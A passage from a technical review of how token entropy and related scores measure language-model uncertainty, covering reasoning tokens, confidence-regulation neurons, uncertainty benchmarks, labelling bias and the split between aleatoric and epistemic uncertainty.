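The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to data. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 60, performance is 32.8 at an entropy of 1 nat, 43.5 at 0.5 nats and 50 at zero. Under this formula, performance improves as training lowers entropy, and stops improving when entropy reaches zero. The formula describes a model's average entropy and performance, so it doesn't imply that a trained model's low-entropy answers are correct.

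The relationship between entropy and performance varies in practice. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes conflicting findings and asks whether entropy affects performance directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training, describes some runs where low entropy was "productive sharpening" and another where entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. It recommends reading entropy together with validation results.

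### High-entropy tokens in reasoning

The mean token entropy of a long chain of reasoning depends mostly on a small minority of its tokens. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems and recorded more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. The lower half can therefore contribute at most 0.005 nats to the mean, while the top fifth contributes at least 0.134.

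Average entropy was highest for words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect steps of reasoning or introduce an assumption, and lowest for word endings and pieces of code or mathematical expressions. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also finds higher entropy at words such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks or corrects its work.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these positions matter by changing the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the low-entropy positions could produce nonsense, but raising it at the high-entropy positions did little harm. High entropy here often marks a place where several next steps are reasonable, rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

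By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that in models that reason about images as well as text, "but" and "however" could have very low entropy even when they marked an important turn. The researchers also counted the points where entropy stayed high over several tokens. Correct answers had fewer of these points than incorrect answers on easy problems, but typically more on hard problems.

This reversal is a serious problem for using entropy to flag wrong answers from a reasoning model. A detector that treats high entropy as a warning would work on the easy problems but tend to flag correct answers on the hard ones. Part of the effect may come from length, since correct answers to hard problems were also longer and so had more opportunities for high entropy.

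Wang and colleagues also tracked how token entropy changed as they trained the Qwen3-14B base model with reinforcement learning. They generated answers with the final model, ran earlier versions over the same text and identified the 20 per cent of positions with the highest entropy in each version. After 1,360 training steps, 86.67 per cent of the final model's high-entropy positions were also high-entropy positions for the base model. Two unrelated selections of that size would share about 20 per cent of their positions. Entropy changed little at positions where it was low, and tended to increase more at positions where the base model's entropy was higher.

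This is evidence that reinforcement learning does not make a model more certain everywhere. However, the final model generated the text, so the base model's entropies were measured on text it might not have written itself. The training recipe also included the raised upper limit of 1.28, which its developers introduced to keep entropy from collapsing, so other recipes may preserve less entropy.

The high-entropy tokens were also important for learning. When Wang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, it scored 63.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 55.8 per cent when they trained it on all tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only about one point. Training on only the other four-fifths substantially reduced performance.

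### Neurons that change confidence

A model's confidence can also change while its preferred answer stays the same. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found individual neurons that have this effect. These neurons work through the last two operations before softmax. Layer normalisation rescales the network's internal state to a standard size, and the state is then multiplied by a matrix to produce the logits.

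Certain directions in the model's internal state have almost no direct effect on the logits, because the unembedding matrix maps them to values near zero. An entropy neuron adds a large amount in one of these directions, which makes the state as a whole larger. Layer normalisation then scales the whole state back to its standard size, shrinking the part that determines the logits.

For a simplified example, suppose the state consists only of a useful part with a length of 3. If a neuron adds 4 in an ignored direction at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5. Normalisation then leaves the useful part three-fifths as large as it would have been without the addition. Logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the entropy rises from 0.595 to 1.006 nats. The order of the tokens stays the same, as it does when the temperature is raised.

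Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron in GPT-2 Small at its average activity, first with normalisation working as usual and then with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant changed the effect on the model's loss little for ordinary neurons, but made it much smaller for the six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

Stolfo and colleagues studied one of these neurons by giving the model 100-token passages, each repeated twice in a row. The model became much more confident during the second copy. When they kept the neuron's activation from exceeding its first-copy average, entropy during the second copy fell by up to a further 70 per cent, so the neuron normally limits the model's confidence. In ordinary text, it slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently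 wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which act directly on the logits to move predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training data. When a model is very uncertain, its predictions tend to be close to these frequencies, so moving towards them usually raises entropy.

Instruction tuning could change entropy by acting on neurons of either type, and acting on entropy neurons could change it with little effect on the answers. The experiments show that this mechanism exists, but they do not show that instruction tuning works through it.

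### Format, phrasing and knowledge

Low entropy in a tuned model can thus come from a learned format as well as from knowledge. The random-character prompts are the clearest case. The large drop in entropy at the start of replies also fits this explanation, because stock openings such as "Sure" and standard refusals can have low entropy whether or not the model knows the answer.

Yang and colleagues note, however, that on tasks with a single correct answer, a low branching factor may simply mean that the model has concentrated its probability on that answer. Their results for the 8B pair are consistent with this, as the tuned model was slightly more certain and nine points more accurate at the lower temperature. The results from Qwen3-14B suggest that training can leave most high-entropy positions high and most low-entropy positions low.

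Entropy can also remain useful in a tuned model when measured at the right position, as Gabriel and Wang found at the first meaningful token of short answers. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so determining whether their method works better or worse on the base versions would require measuring both versions at the token that carries the answer.

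## Benchmarks of entropy as a predictor of wrong answers

Researchers compare entropy with other uncertainty scores by testing how well each one separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones. On short factual questions, mean entropy usually does better than chance, but scores based on the probability of the answer often match or beat it. The ranking of methods depends on how a study decides which answers are right.

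### How a benchmark works

In these benchmarks, a model answers questions that have reference answers, often using greedy decoding. Researchers apply a rule to label each answer right or wrong, compute its uncertainty scores, and use a measure such as AUROC to test whether wrong answers tend to have higher scores.

The scores that take the least compute need only the one answer the model has already written. They include mean and maximum entropy and two surprisal scores, perplexity and sequence probability. Sequence probability is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities, and a low value counts as a sign of error. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.41. Ranking answers from high to low sequence probability gives the same order as ranking them from low to high summed surprisal.

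More expensive scores compare several sampled answers to the same question, or ask the model whether its answer is true.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

AUROC requires every answer to be labelled right or wrong. Translations and summaries get graded quality scores, so a study has to choose a cut-off before it can compute AUROC. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) object that researchers have chosen these cut-offs arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. They use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead, which works with graded scores.

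To compute it, one rejects the answer with the highest uncertainty, takes the average quality of the remaining answers, and repeats. The result is a curve of average quality against the share of answers rejected. An oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer gives the best possible curve. Random rejection leaves the expected quality unchanged. If *A* is the area under each curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

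Take again the five answers from the AUROC example, with entropies of 1.2 and 0.4 nats for the wrong ones and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for the right ones. The accuracy of the remaining answers is:

| Answers rejected | By entropy | By the oracle | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

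If the average of each column is used as its area, the PRR is (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600), or 0.75. The AUROC for the same answers was 0.83. A perfect uncertainty score has a PRR of 1, a useless one has a PRR of about 0, and a negative PRR means that rejecting the most uncertain answers lowers the average quality. PRR and AUROC values are not directly comparable, since chance level is 0 for PRR and 0.5 for AUROC. Vashurin and colleagues label their published PRRs "50%", presumably because their curves stop once half of the answers have been rejected.

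### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 so that differences in wording would not count as uncertainty about the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) used it to detect false answers.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital in one of four ways:

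| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 |

The procedure samples several answers from the model and uses a second model to check, for each pair, whether each answer follows from the other. Two answers go into the same group only if both follow, so the three wordings of "Canberra" form one group and "Sydney" forms another. The probabilities add up to 0.80 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.500 nats, compared with 1.320 nats over the four separate wordings. If every answer were a wording of "Canberra", the semantic entropy would be zero, however the probability was divided among the wordings.

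A few samples cover only part of what a model might say, and implementations estimate the group probabilities differently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) adds up the sequence probabilities of the distinct answers in each group. Vashurin and colleagues also weight each group by its share of the samples. When an interface returns only text, that share can be used as the probability, so eight "Canberra" answers out of ten would give that group an estimated probability of 0.80.

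A related score, the degree matrix, is 1 minus the average similarity between all pairs of sampled answers, without grouping them first. If the similarity is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 when they don't, eight answers for Canberra and two for Sydney give an uncertainty of 1 − (64 + 4)/100, or 0.32. This is the chance that two answers drawn with replacement from the ten disagree.

Both methods cost several generations per question, plus the comparisons. Neither can flag an error that the model repeats in every sample.

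### Results on short answers

The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues extends a software library that *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced. For questions, they tested the base versions of Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2 on CoQA (questions within a conversation about a passage), TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the quality measure was AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether two texts agree on the facts. On the other two, it was accuracy. Each cell below gives the PRR for Stable LM and then for Mistral:

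| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.08 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.43 |
| Perplexity | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.43 |
| Sequence probability | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
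| Degree matrix | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.44 |

On TriviaQA, mean entropy predicts wrong answers as well as either surprisal score and slightly better than semantic entropy. The TriviaQA prompts included five worked examples, and the reference answers average about four tokens. A base model that copies this format has few ways to vary its wording, which may be why grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, did not help.

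The one serious failure is in the MMLU column, where mean entropy was nearly useless for Stable LM. Its PRR was 0.08, while perplexity reached 0.41 on the same answers. Both scores average over the same positions, so the difference must come from how the model spread probability over tokens it didn't choose. Mean entropy had no such problem on Mistral, so testing it only on that model would not have revealed the failure.

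Sequence probability tied for the highest mean PRR for both models. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies omit this baseline and compare new methods only with entropy-based scores, which often do worse. This can make a new method look like a larger advance than it is.

P(True) asks a model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability that it responds "true". It worked badly here, with mean PRRs of 0.03 for Stable LM and −0.03 for Mistral. GPT-4o-mini, which is larger and instruction-tuned, did better when asked to state its confidence. On MMLU, one such method reached a PRR of 0.44, compared with 0.29 for semantic entropy estimated from sample counts. On CoQA, semantic entropy reached 0.31, and none of the stated-confidence methods exceeded 0.28.

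The token-level results all come from base models. Instruction tuning can change entropies greatly, so the table is weak evidence about how mean entropy would perform on the chat versions.

### Results on longer outputs

Vashurin and colleagues also tested translation from French and German into English, and summarisation of news articles. They then pooled the outputs from all seven datasets and both models and split them by length into bands of roughly equal size. The PRRs, with AlignScore as the quality measure, were:

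| Characters in output | Mean entropy | Perplexity | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
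| 211–1,000 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The extra samples help for outputs of about 25 characters or more. Mean entropy does worst of the five in every length band except the shortest. A likely reason for its decline is that predictable tokens dilute the average, but the bands also contain different tasks. Outputs of one or two characters are probably mostly multiple-choice letters, and the longest ones include summaries and worked mathematics. The table can't separate the effects of length and task.

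TokenSAR tries to counter dilution by giving more weight to the tokens that matter. It deletes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning changes, and uses the result to weight that token's surprisal. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the last word would get most of the weight. TokenSAR scored almost the same as perplexity in every band, including 0.26 against 0.27 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters. A fuller version, SAR, also samples several answers and treats those that resemble the others as more certain. It scored 0.67 in that band.

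On translation, the best method depended on the quality measure. COMET is a model that rates translations, and under it mean entropy was the best score for Mistral on both language pairs. Under AlignScore, the degree matrix did much better:

| Mistral translations | Mean entropy | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, COMET | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| French, AlignScore | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
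| German, COMET | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| German, AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

For each language, the two rows use the same translations and uncertainty scores but grade the translations differently. This difference in grading changes whether sampling is worth the extra computation.

Mean entropy did worst on summaries, where its PRR under AlignScore was −0.41 for Stable LM and −0.33 for Mistral. These negative scores suggest that the models were more certain about their worse summaries. But nearly all the summaries failed, with an average AlignScore of only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral out of a maximum of 1, so the test mostly ranked bad summaries against one another.

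### Maximum entropy and single claims

For a long text, it is often more useful to know which claim is doubtful than to have one score for the whole. Vashurin and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write biographies of 100 people in four languages. An automatic pipeline based on GPT-4 extracted the claims and judged whether each was supported. Each uncertainty score then used only the tokens that belonged to the claim. With unsupported claims as the positive class, the AUROCs were:

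| Model and language | Maximum entropy | Perplexity | Sequence probability | Claim-conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Yi, Chinese | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Maximum entropy was modestly useful in English and close to chance in Russian and Chinese. It was about as good as the two surprisal scores, except in Russian, where sequence probability was clearly better.

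Claim-conditioned probability did best because it leaves out some of the uncertainty that has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. Suppose a model writes "She was born in 1912" in a biography, and at the last word it gave "1912" a probability of 0.45, "1913" 0.25 and "Paris" 0.30. Only "1913" contradicts the claim. "Paris" would have begun a different statement, which might also be true, but entropy still counts the choice between a year and a city as uncertainty. Claim-conditioned probability uses a natural language inference model to drop the alternatives that neither support nor contradict the original, and computes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64. It then multiplies the values for all the tokens in the claim.

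The labels look fairly reliable. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.98 against human annotation on 97 English claims and 0.89 on samples in each of the other three languages. The gap between English and the other languages is harder to interpret because the models also differ.

### Comparisons from 2026

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 uncertainty methods on newer models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3. In one setting, the models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, the AUROCs were:

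| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.694 | 0.376 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.387 |
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.473 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.459 |
| Degree matrix | 0.699 | 0.457 |

On TriviaQA, the five scores are within four points of one another, and the two that need repeated sampling do no better than perplexity. This agrees with the earlier benchmark on short answers, which used a different model and ranking measure.

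The AUROCs for GSM8K are below chance, so wrong answers tended to have lower mean entropy than right ones. A model this small can rarely solve a multi-step problem without working through it. Other figures in the study imply an error rate of about 98 per cent, so each AUROC depends on a few right answers, and the stated margins are about five points either way. Even so, the AUROC for mean entropy is more than twice that margin below 0.5. This result is a reason to avoid applying an entropy threshold to tasks that the model can hardly do.

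On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.638 and mean entropy 0.552, each with a margin of more than four points.

Ou and colleagues conclude that the degree matrix and a closely related method perform best overall, followed by sequence probability. Their overall ranking averages seven measures, some of which compare a score directly with the observed accuracy, as if the score were a probability. Entropy is not a probability, so its results on those measures depend on how one converts it. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for someone who only wants to sort answers from most to least doubtful.

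Surprisal scores can also account for meaning without repeated sampling. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens in advance. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the chosen token's group and any others that could begin the same text. If a model gives "television" 0.5, "TV" 0.4 and "radio" 0.1, the group containing "television" and "TV" has a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for "television" alone.

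In tests of six open models on factual questions, grouping raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, from 0.72 to 0.75 on WebQuestions and from 0.87 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. It improved on plain answer probability in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The groups ignore context, so a word with two meanings can be grouped with the wrong words. The gains are modest, but the method adds very little computation. The same grouping could in principle be applied before computing entropy.

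AUROCs vary much more between studies than between methods. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TriviaQA, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.882 in this study, while *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* reported 0.751 for answer perplexity. The two surprisal scores should rank short answers similarly, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in prompts, questions and marking rules.

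### Faulty correctness labels

Most benchmarks mark answers automatically, often with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference answer share in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the F1 score combines the two. Several well-known studies count an answer as right if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

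Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Recall is 1, but precision is 1/6, so the F1 score is 0.29 and the rule marks the answer wrong even though it is correct. If the reference is instead that full sentence and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", five of the six words match, so the F1 score is 0.83 and the rule accepts the wrong answer.

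Santilli and colleagues worked out what such errors do to AUROC. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves towards chance, but the ranking stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1. A benchmark with noisy but unbiased labels would therefore still rank the best method first, given enough questions.

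This no longer holds if the errors and the score have a common cause. Santilli and colleagues give the example of rare words, which can raise a model's uncertainty and also make a correct answer less likely to match the reference word for word. The rule then marks many of the uncertain answers wrong for reasons unrelated to their truth, and these count as errors that the uncertainty score predicted.

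### Length bias

Santilli and colleagues studied in detail how answer length affects both uncertainty scores and correctness labels. Each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a factor below 1, so long answers tend to get high uncertainty scores. They also tend to count as wrong under ROUGE-L F1. This shared dependence on length can make an uncertainty score look informative even if it isn't.

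Suppose a benchmark has 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with 50 right and 50 wrong in each group. Length then carries no information about correctness, and an uncertainty score based only on length, with long answers scored as more uncertain, has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the marking rule wrongly rejects 25 of the 50 long right answers, two-thirds of the 75 answers marked right are short, compared with two-fifths of the 125 marked wrong. The measured AUROC of length is then 0.63, with ties counted as half.

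Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in real benchmarks. They gave four instruction-tuned models questions from four datasets and asked for a single brief but complete sentence. They computed the AUROC of eight uncertainty methods under seven marking rules. Under the rules based on word overlap or text similarity, answer length alone was competitive with genuine uncertainty methods. When language models did the marking, length came last. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also shifted greatly between rules.

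Four people marked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to test which marking rules could be trusted. The two rules based on language models, AlignScore and a prompted Qwen2.5-72B, agreed most with the human marks, followed by ROUGE-L recall. ROUGE-L recall doesn't penalise extra words, but this means it would also accept "Sydney or Canberra" when the correct answer is "Canberra". ROUGE-L F1 was very sensitive to the cut-off for counting an answer as correct, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

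Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in the 2023 paper *LM-Polygraph*. The later benchmark is less exposed to this bias because it scores answers to its questions with AlignScore or accuracy, and sequence probability still does well there. Length bias can hardly explain sequence probability's good results on multiple-choice questions, because nearly all the answers are equally short.

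Language models that mark answers can add their own biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model marks the answers and contributes to the uncertainty score, its mistakes will affect both. Something similar might explain why, in the translation results above, the degree matrix beat mean entropy under AlignScore but lost to it under COMET. The degree matrix relies on a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and AlignScore was partly trained on the same kind of task, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. The pattern could also arise because AlignScore and COMET reward different qualities in a translation.

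### Accuracy over groups of queries

Plain entropy is more likely to work for estimating how often a model is right than for finding its individual errors. The estimate requires learning how often the model is wrong at each level of entropy, using answers already marked right or wrong.

Vashurin and colleagues tested two ways to convert uncertainty scores into confidence values. One sorts a set of graded answers into bins by uncertainty and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence for new answers in that bin. The other fits a curve on which confidence always falls as uncertainty rises, which keeps the original order of the answers. Both methods gave confidence values much closer to the actual quality than rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 did. The fitted curve left the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of mean entropy unchanged.

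Once a system has such a table, it can estimate its accuracy on new queries without anyone marking the answers. Suppose answers with low, medium and high entropy were right 90, 70 and 40 per cent of the time. If one day's 1,000 answers split 500, 300 and 200 across these bins, the expected accuracy is 74 per cent. If the next day's split is 200, 300 and 500, it drops to 59 per cent. An operator could tell that something had changed, but not which of the high-entropy answers were wrong.

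Memoli Buffa and Del Corro built *Entropy Sentinel* for this kind of monitoring, with their trained classifier in place of the bins. Their tests include some of the results that most favor true entropy over surprisal, such as the wide gap for GPT-OSS 20B on MATH. Averaging over a group cancels many of the errors that make entropy unreliable for a single answer, but not an error that affects the whole group. If a new kind of question gets confident wrong answers, or an update to the model lowers all of its entropies, the accuracy estimate will be too high until someone grades a fresh sample and fits the relation again.

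## Tests with a known right amount of uncertainty

Ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model's answers are right, but not how uncertain the model should have been. To determine that, researchers need a reference outside the model's own predictions, such as the true odds of an event, a count of how often each answer occurs in text, or the predictions of a much larger model.

### Two models of a coin

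Suppose two models predict the toss of a coin. One has the information that the coin is fair, and the other has no information about it. Both give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so both distributions have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The first model's uncertainty is aleatoric, because nothing else about the coin would improve its forecast. The second model's uncertainty is at least partly epistemic, because the coin might be biased and more information could reveal that. Since the two distributions are identical, any function of the distribution alone has the same value for both models.

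The two models' predictions can diverge as they see more tosses. After ten heads in a row, the informed model still gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the ignorant model gives it 11/12 if it began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Even before the first toss, the models differ on the probability of two heads in two tosses, which is 1/4 for the informed model and 1/3 for the ignorant one. Token entropy misses this difference because it uses only the distribution for one toss.

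Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this argument. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with the true distribution, $p^*$, after grouping answers by meaning as semantic entropy does. The model's total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = H(p^*) + \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

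The entropy of the true distribution, $H(p^*)$, is the aleatoric part. The last term, which they count as epistemic uncertainty, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one.

For any prediction over *K* answers, one possible truth makes the model's epistemic uncertainty zero and another makes it at least ln *K*. It is zero if the truth matches the prediction exactly. If the only right answer is the one the model gave the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/*K*, so the divergence is at least ln *K*. For the 50:50 coin prediction, the epistemic uncertainty is zero if the coin is fair and 0.693 nats if it has two heads.

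### Why entropy works with one right answer

Tomov and colleagues also show why entropy does well on benchmarks such as TriviaQA. If only one answer is right, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is the surprisal of the right answer. High entropy then rules out strong confidence in that answer. For example, with two possible answers and an entropy of 0.500 nats, neither answer has a probability above 0.8, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.223 nats.

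Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee, because a model can give a wrong answer a probability close to 1. The model's average loss, which is the average surprisal of the right answers, limits how common such errors can be. Suppose this average is 0.3 nats, and on 80 per cent of questions the model gives some answer a probability of at least 0.99. When one of these confident answers is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.01, and so a surprisal of at least 4.605 nats. If more than about 8 per cent of the confident answers were wrong, those errors alone would push the average above 0.3 nats. If the average were 3 nats, up to 81 per cent of the confident answers could be wrong.

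So the argument holds only for models that do well on the questions. This may help explain why mean entropy ranked answers worse than chance when Ou and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that got nearly all of the mathematics problems wrong.

### Questions with several right answers

Neither guarantee holds once a question has several right answers. One of the questions that Tomov and colleagues use asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*. They found 188 supporting passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives a reference distribution of 0.67 and 0.33. Three possible predictions compare with it as follows:

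| Elsa, Anna | Entropy of prediction (nats) | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.33 | 0.631 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.062 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.878 |

The prediction with by far the lowest entropy is the furthest from the reference.

Tomov and colleagues built such distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two existing sets of questions with multiple answers. They searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both the question's keywords and a candidate answer, and used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. They call the resulting datasets MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*.

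They then measured how often an uncertainty score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The results for semantic entropy were:

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
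| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Disagreement between models did no better. An ensemble of the three models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA but 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues give an extreme case in which each member of an ensemble is certain of a different answer. Disagreement is then at its maximum, but the averaged prediction is exactly right if all the answers are actually equally likely.

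On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores ranked worse than chance. This makes sense because high entropy can be a sign that a model has learned more of the good answers. If a question has ten equally good answers, a model that has learned all ten should have an entropy of about 2.3 nats, while a model that has learned only one may have an entropy near zero.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. From the 1-billion- to the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.55 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers and guess widely, so their high entropy coincides with ignorance. The score did not fall in this way on AmbigQA\*, perhaps because some of the ambiguity there comes from loose wording rather than from questions that truly have several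 answers.

The reference distributions are based on how often a fact appears in Wikipedia, which may not be the right probability for an answer. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally essential to a fire, but the counts give them 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The discrepancy matters little here, since a model that treated all three equally would have an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.006 nats. When Tomov and colleagues treated the counts as uncertain estimates, the scores fell further. They take this as support for their finding, but a noisier target would lower any method's score.

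A more serious problem is that a model can be far from the reference without giving false answers. A model that always answers "Elsa" has a large epistemic uncertainty by this measure, yet it is never wrong. Tomov and colleagues found that the tuned models' entropies fell to zero on most questions, including ambiguous ones, which made their predictions fit the reference worse on average. Someone who wants only one correct name might not mind this. The near-chance results therefore show that entropy doesn't measure how well a model has learned the range of right answers, but it might still flag false answers to the same questions.

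### A larger model as the reference

Most running text doesn't come with a list of correct next words to count. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use a much larger model as a proxy for the truth. One of their examples is the text "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many.

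In one experiment, a small and a large model were run over the same text. If the small model was uncertain about a token but the large model's entropy was close to zero, the small model's uncertainty was labeled epistemic, because a better model could predict the token. If both models were uncertain, the small model's uncertainty was labeled aleatoric. The tokens that only the large model could predict tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms.

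Ahdritz and colleagues then trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's internal state. Small and large models tend to be uncertain in the same places, so a probe could score well just by recovering the small model's entropy. To prevent this, they trained separate probes on narrow bands of entropy, such as 2 to 3. They also balanced the labels and the preceding tokens, since any model is likely to be uncertain after a full stop. For the LLaMA models, they used Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended, because a large model that had memorised an article would be confident for a reason the small one couldn't detect.

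Linear probes reached AUROCs above 0.9, and probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on other text, such as code. This fits the coin argument, because two positions with the same entropy can have internal states that a probe can tell apart.

The test was easier than the actual problem because Ahdritz and colleagues left out intermediate cases. Within each band, the large model was either nearly certain or about as uncertain as the small one. Their labels also count the large model's uncertainty as aleatoric even when it comes from missing knowledge, as they acknowledge. For example, if neither model has learned an obscure date, the method labels the date unknowable.

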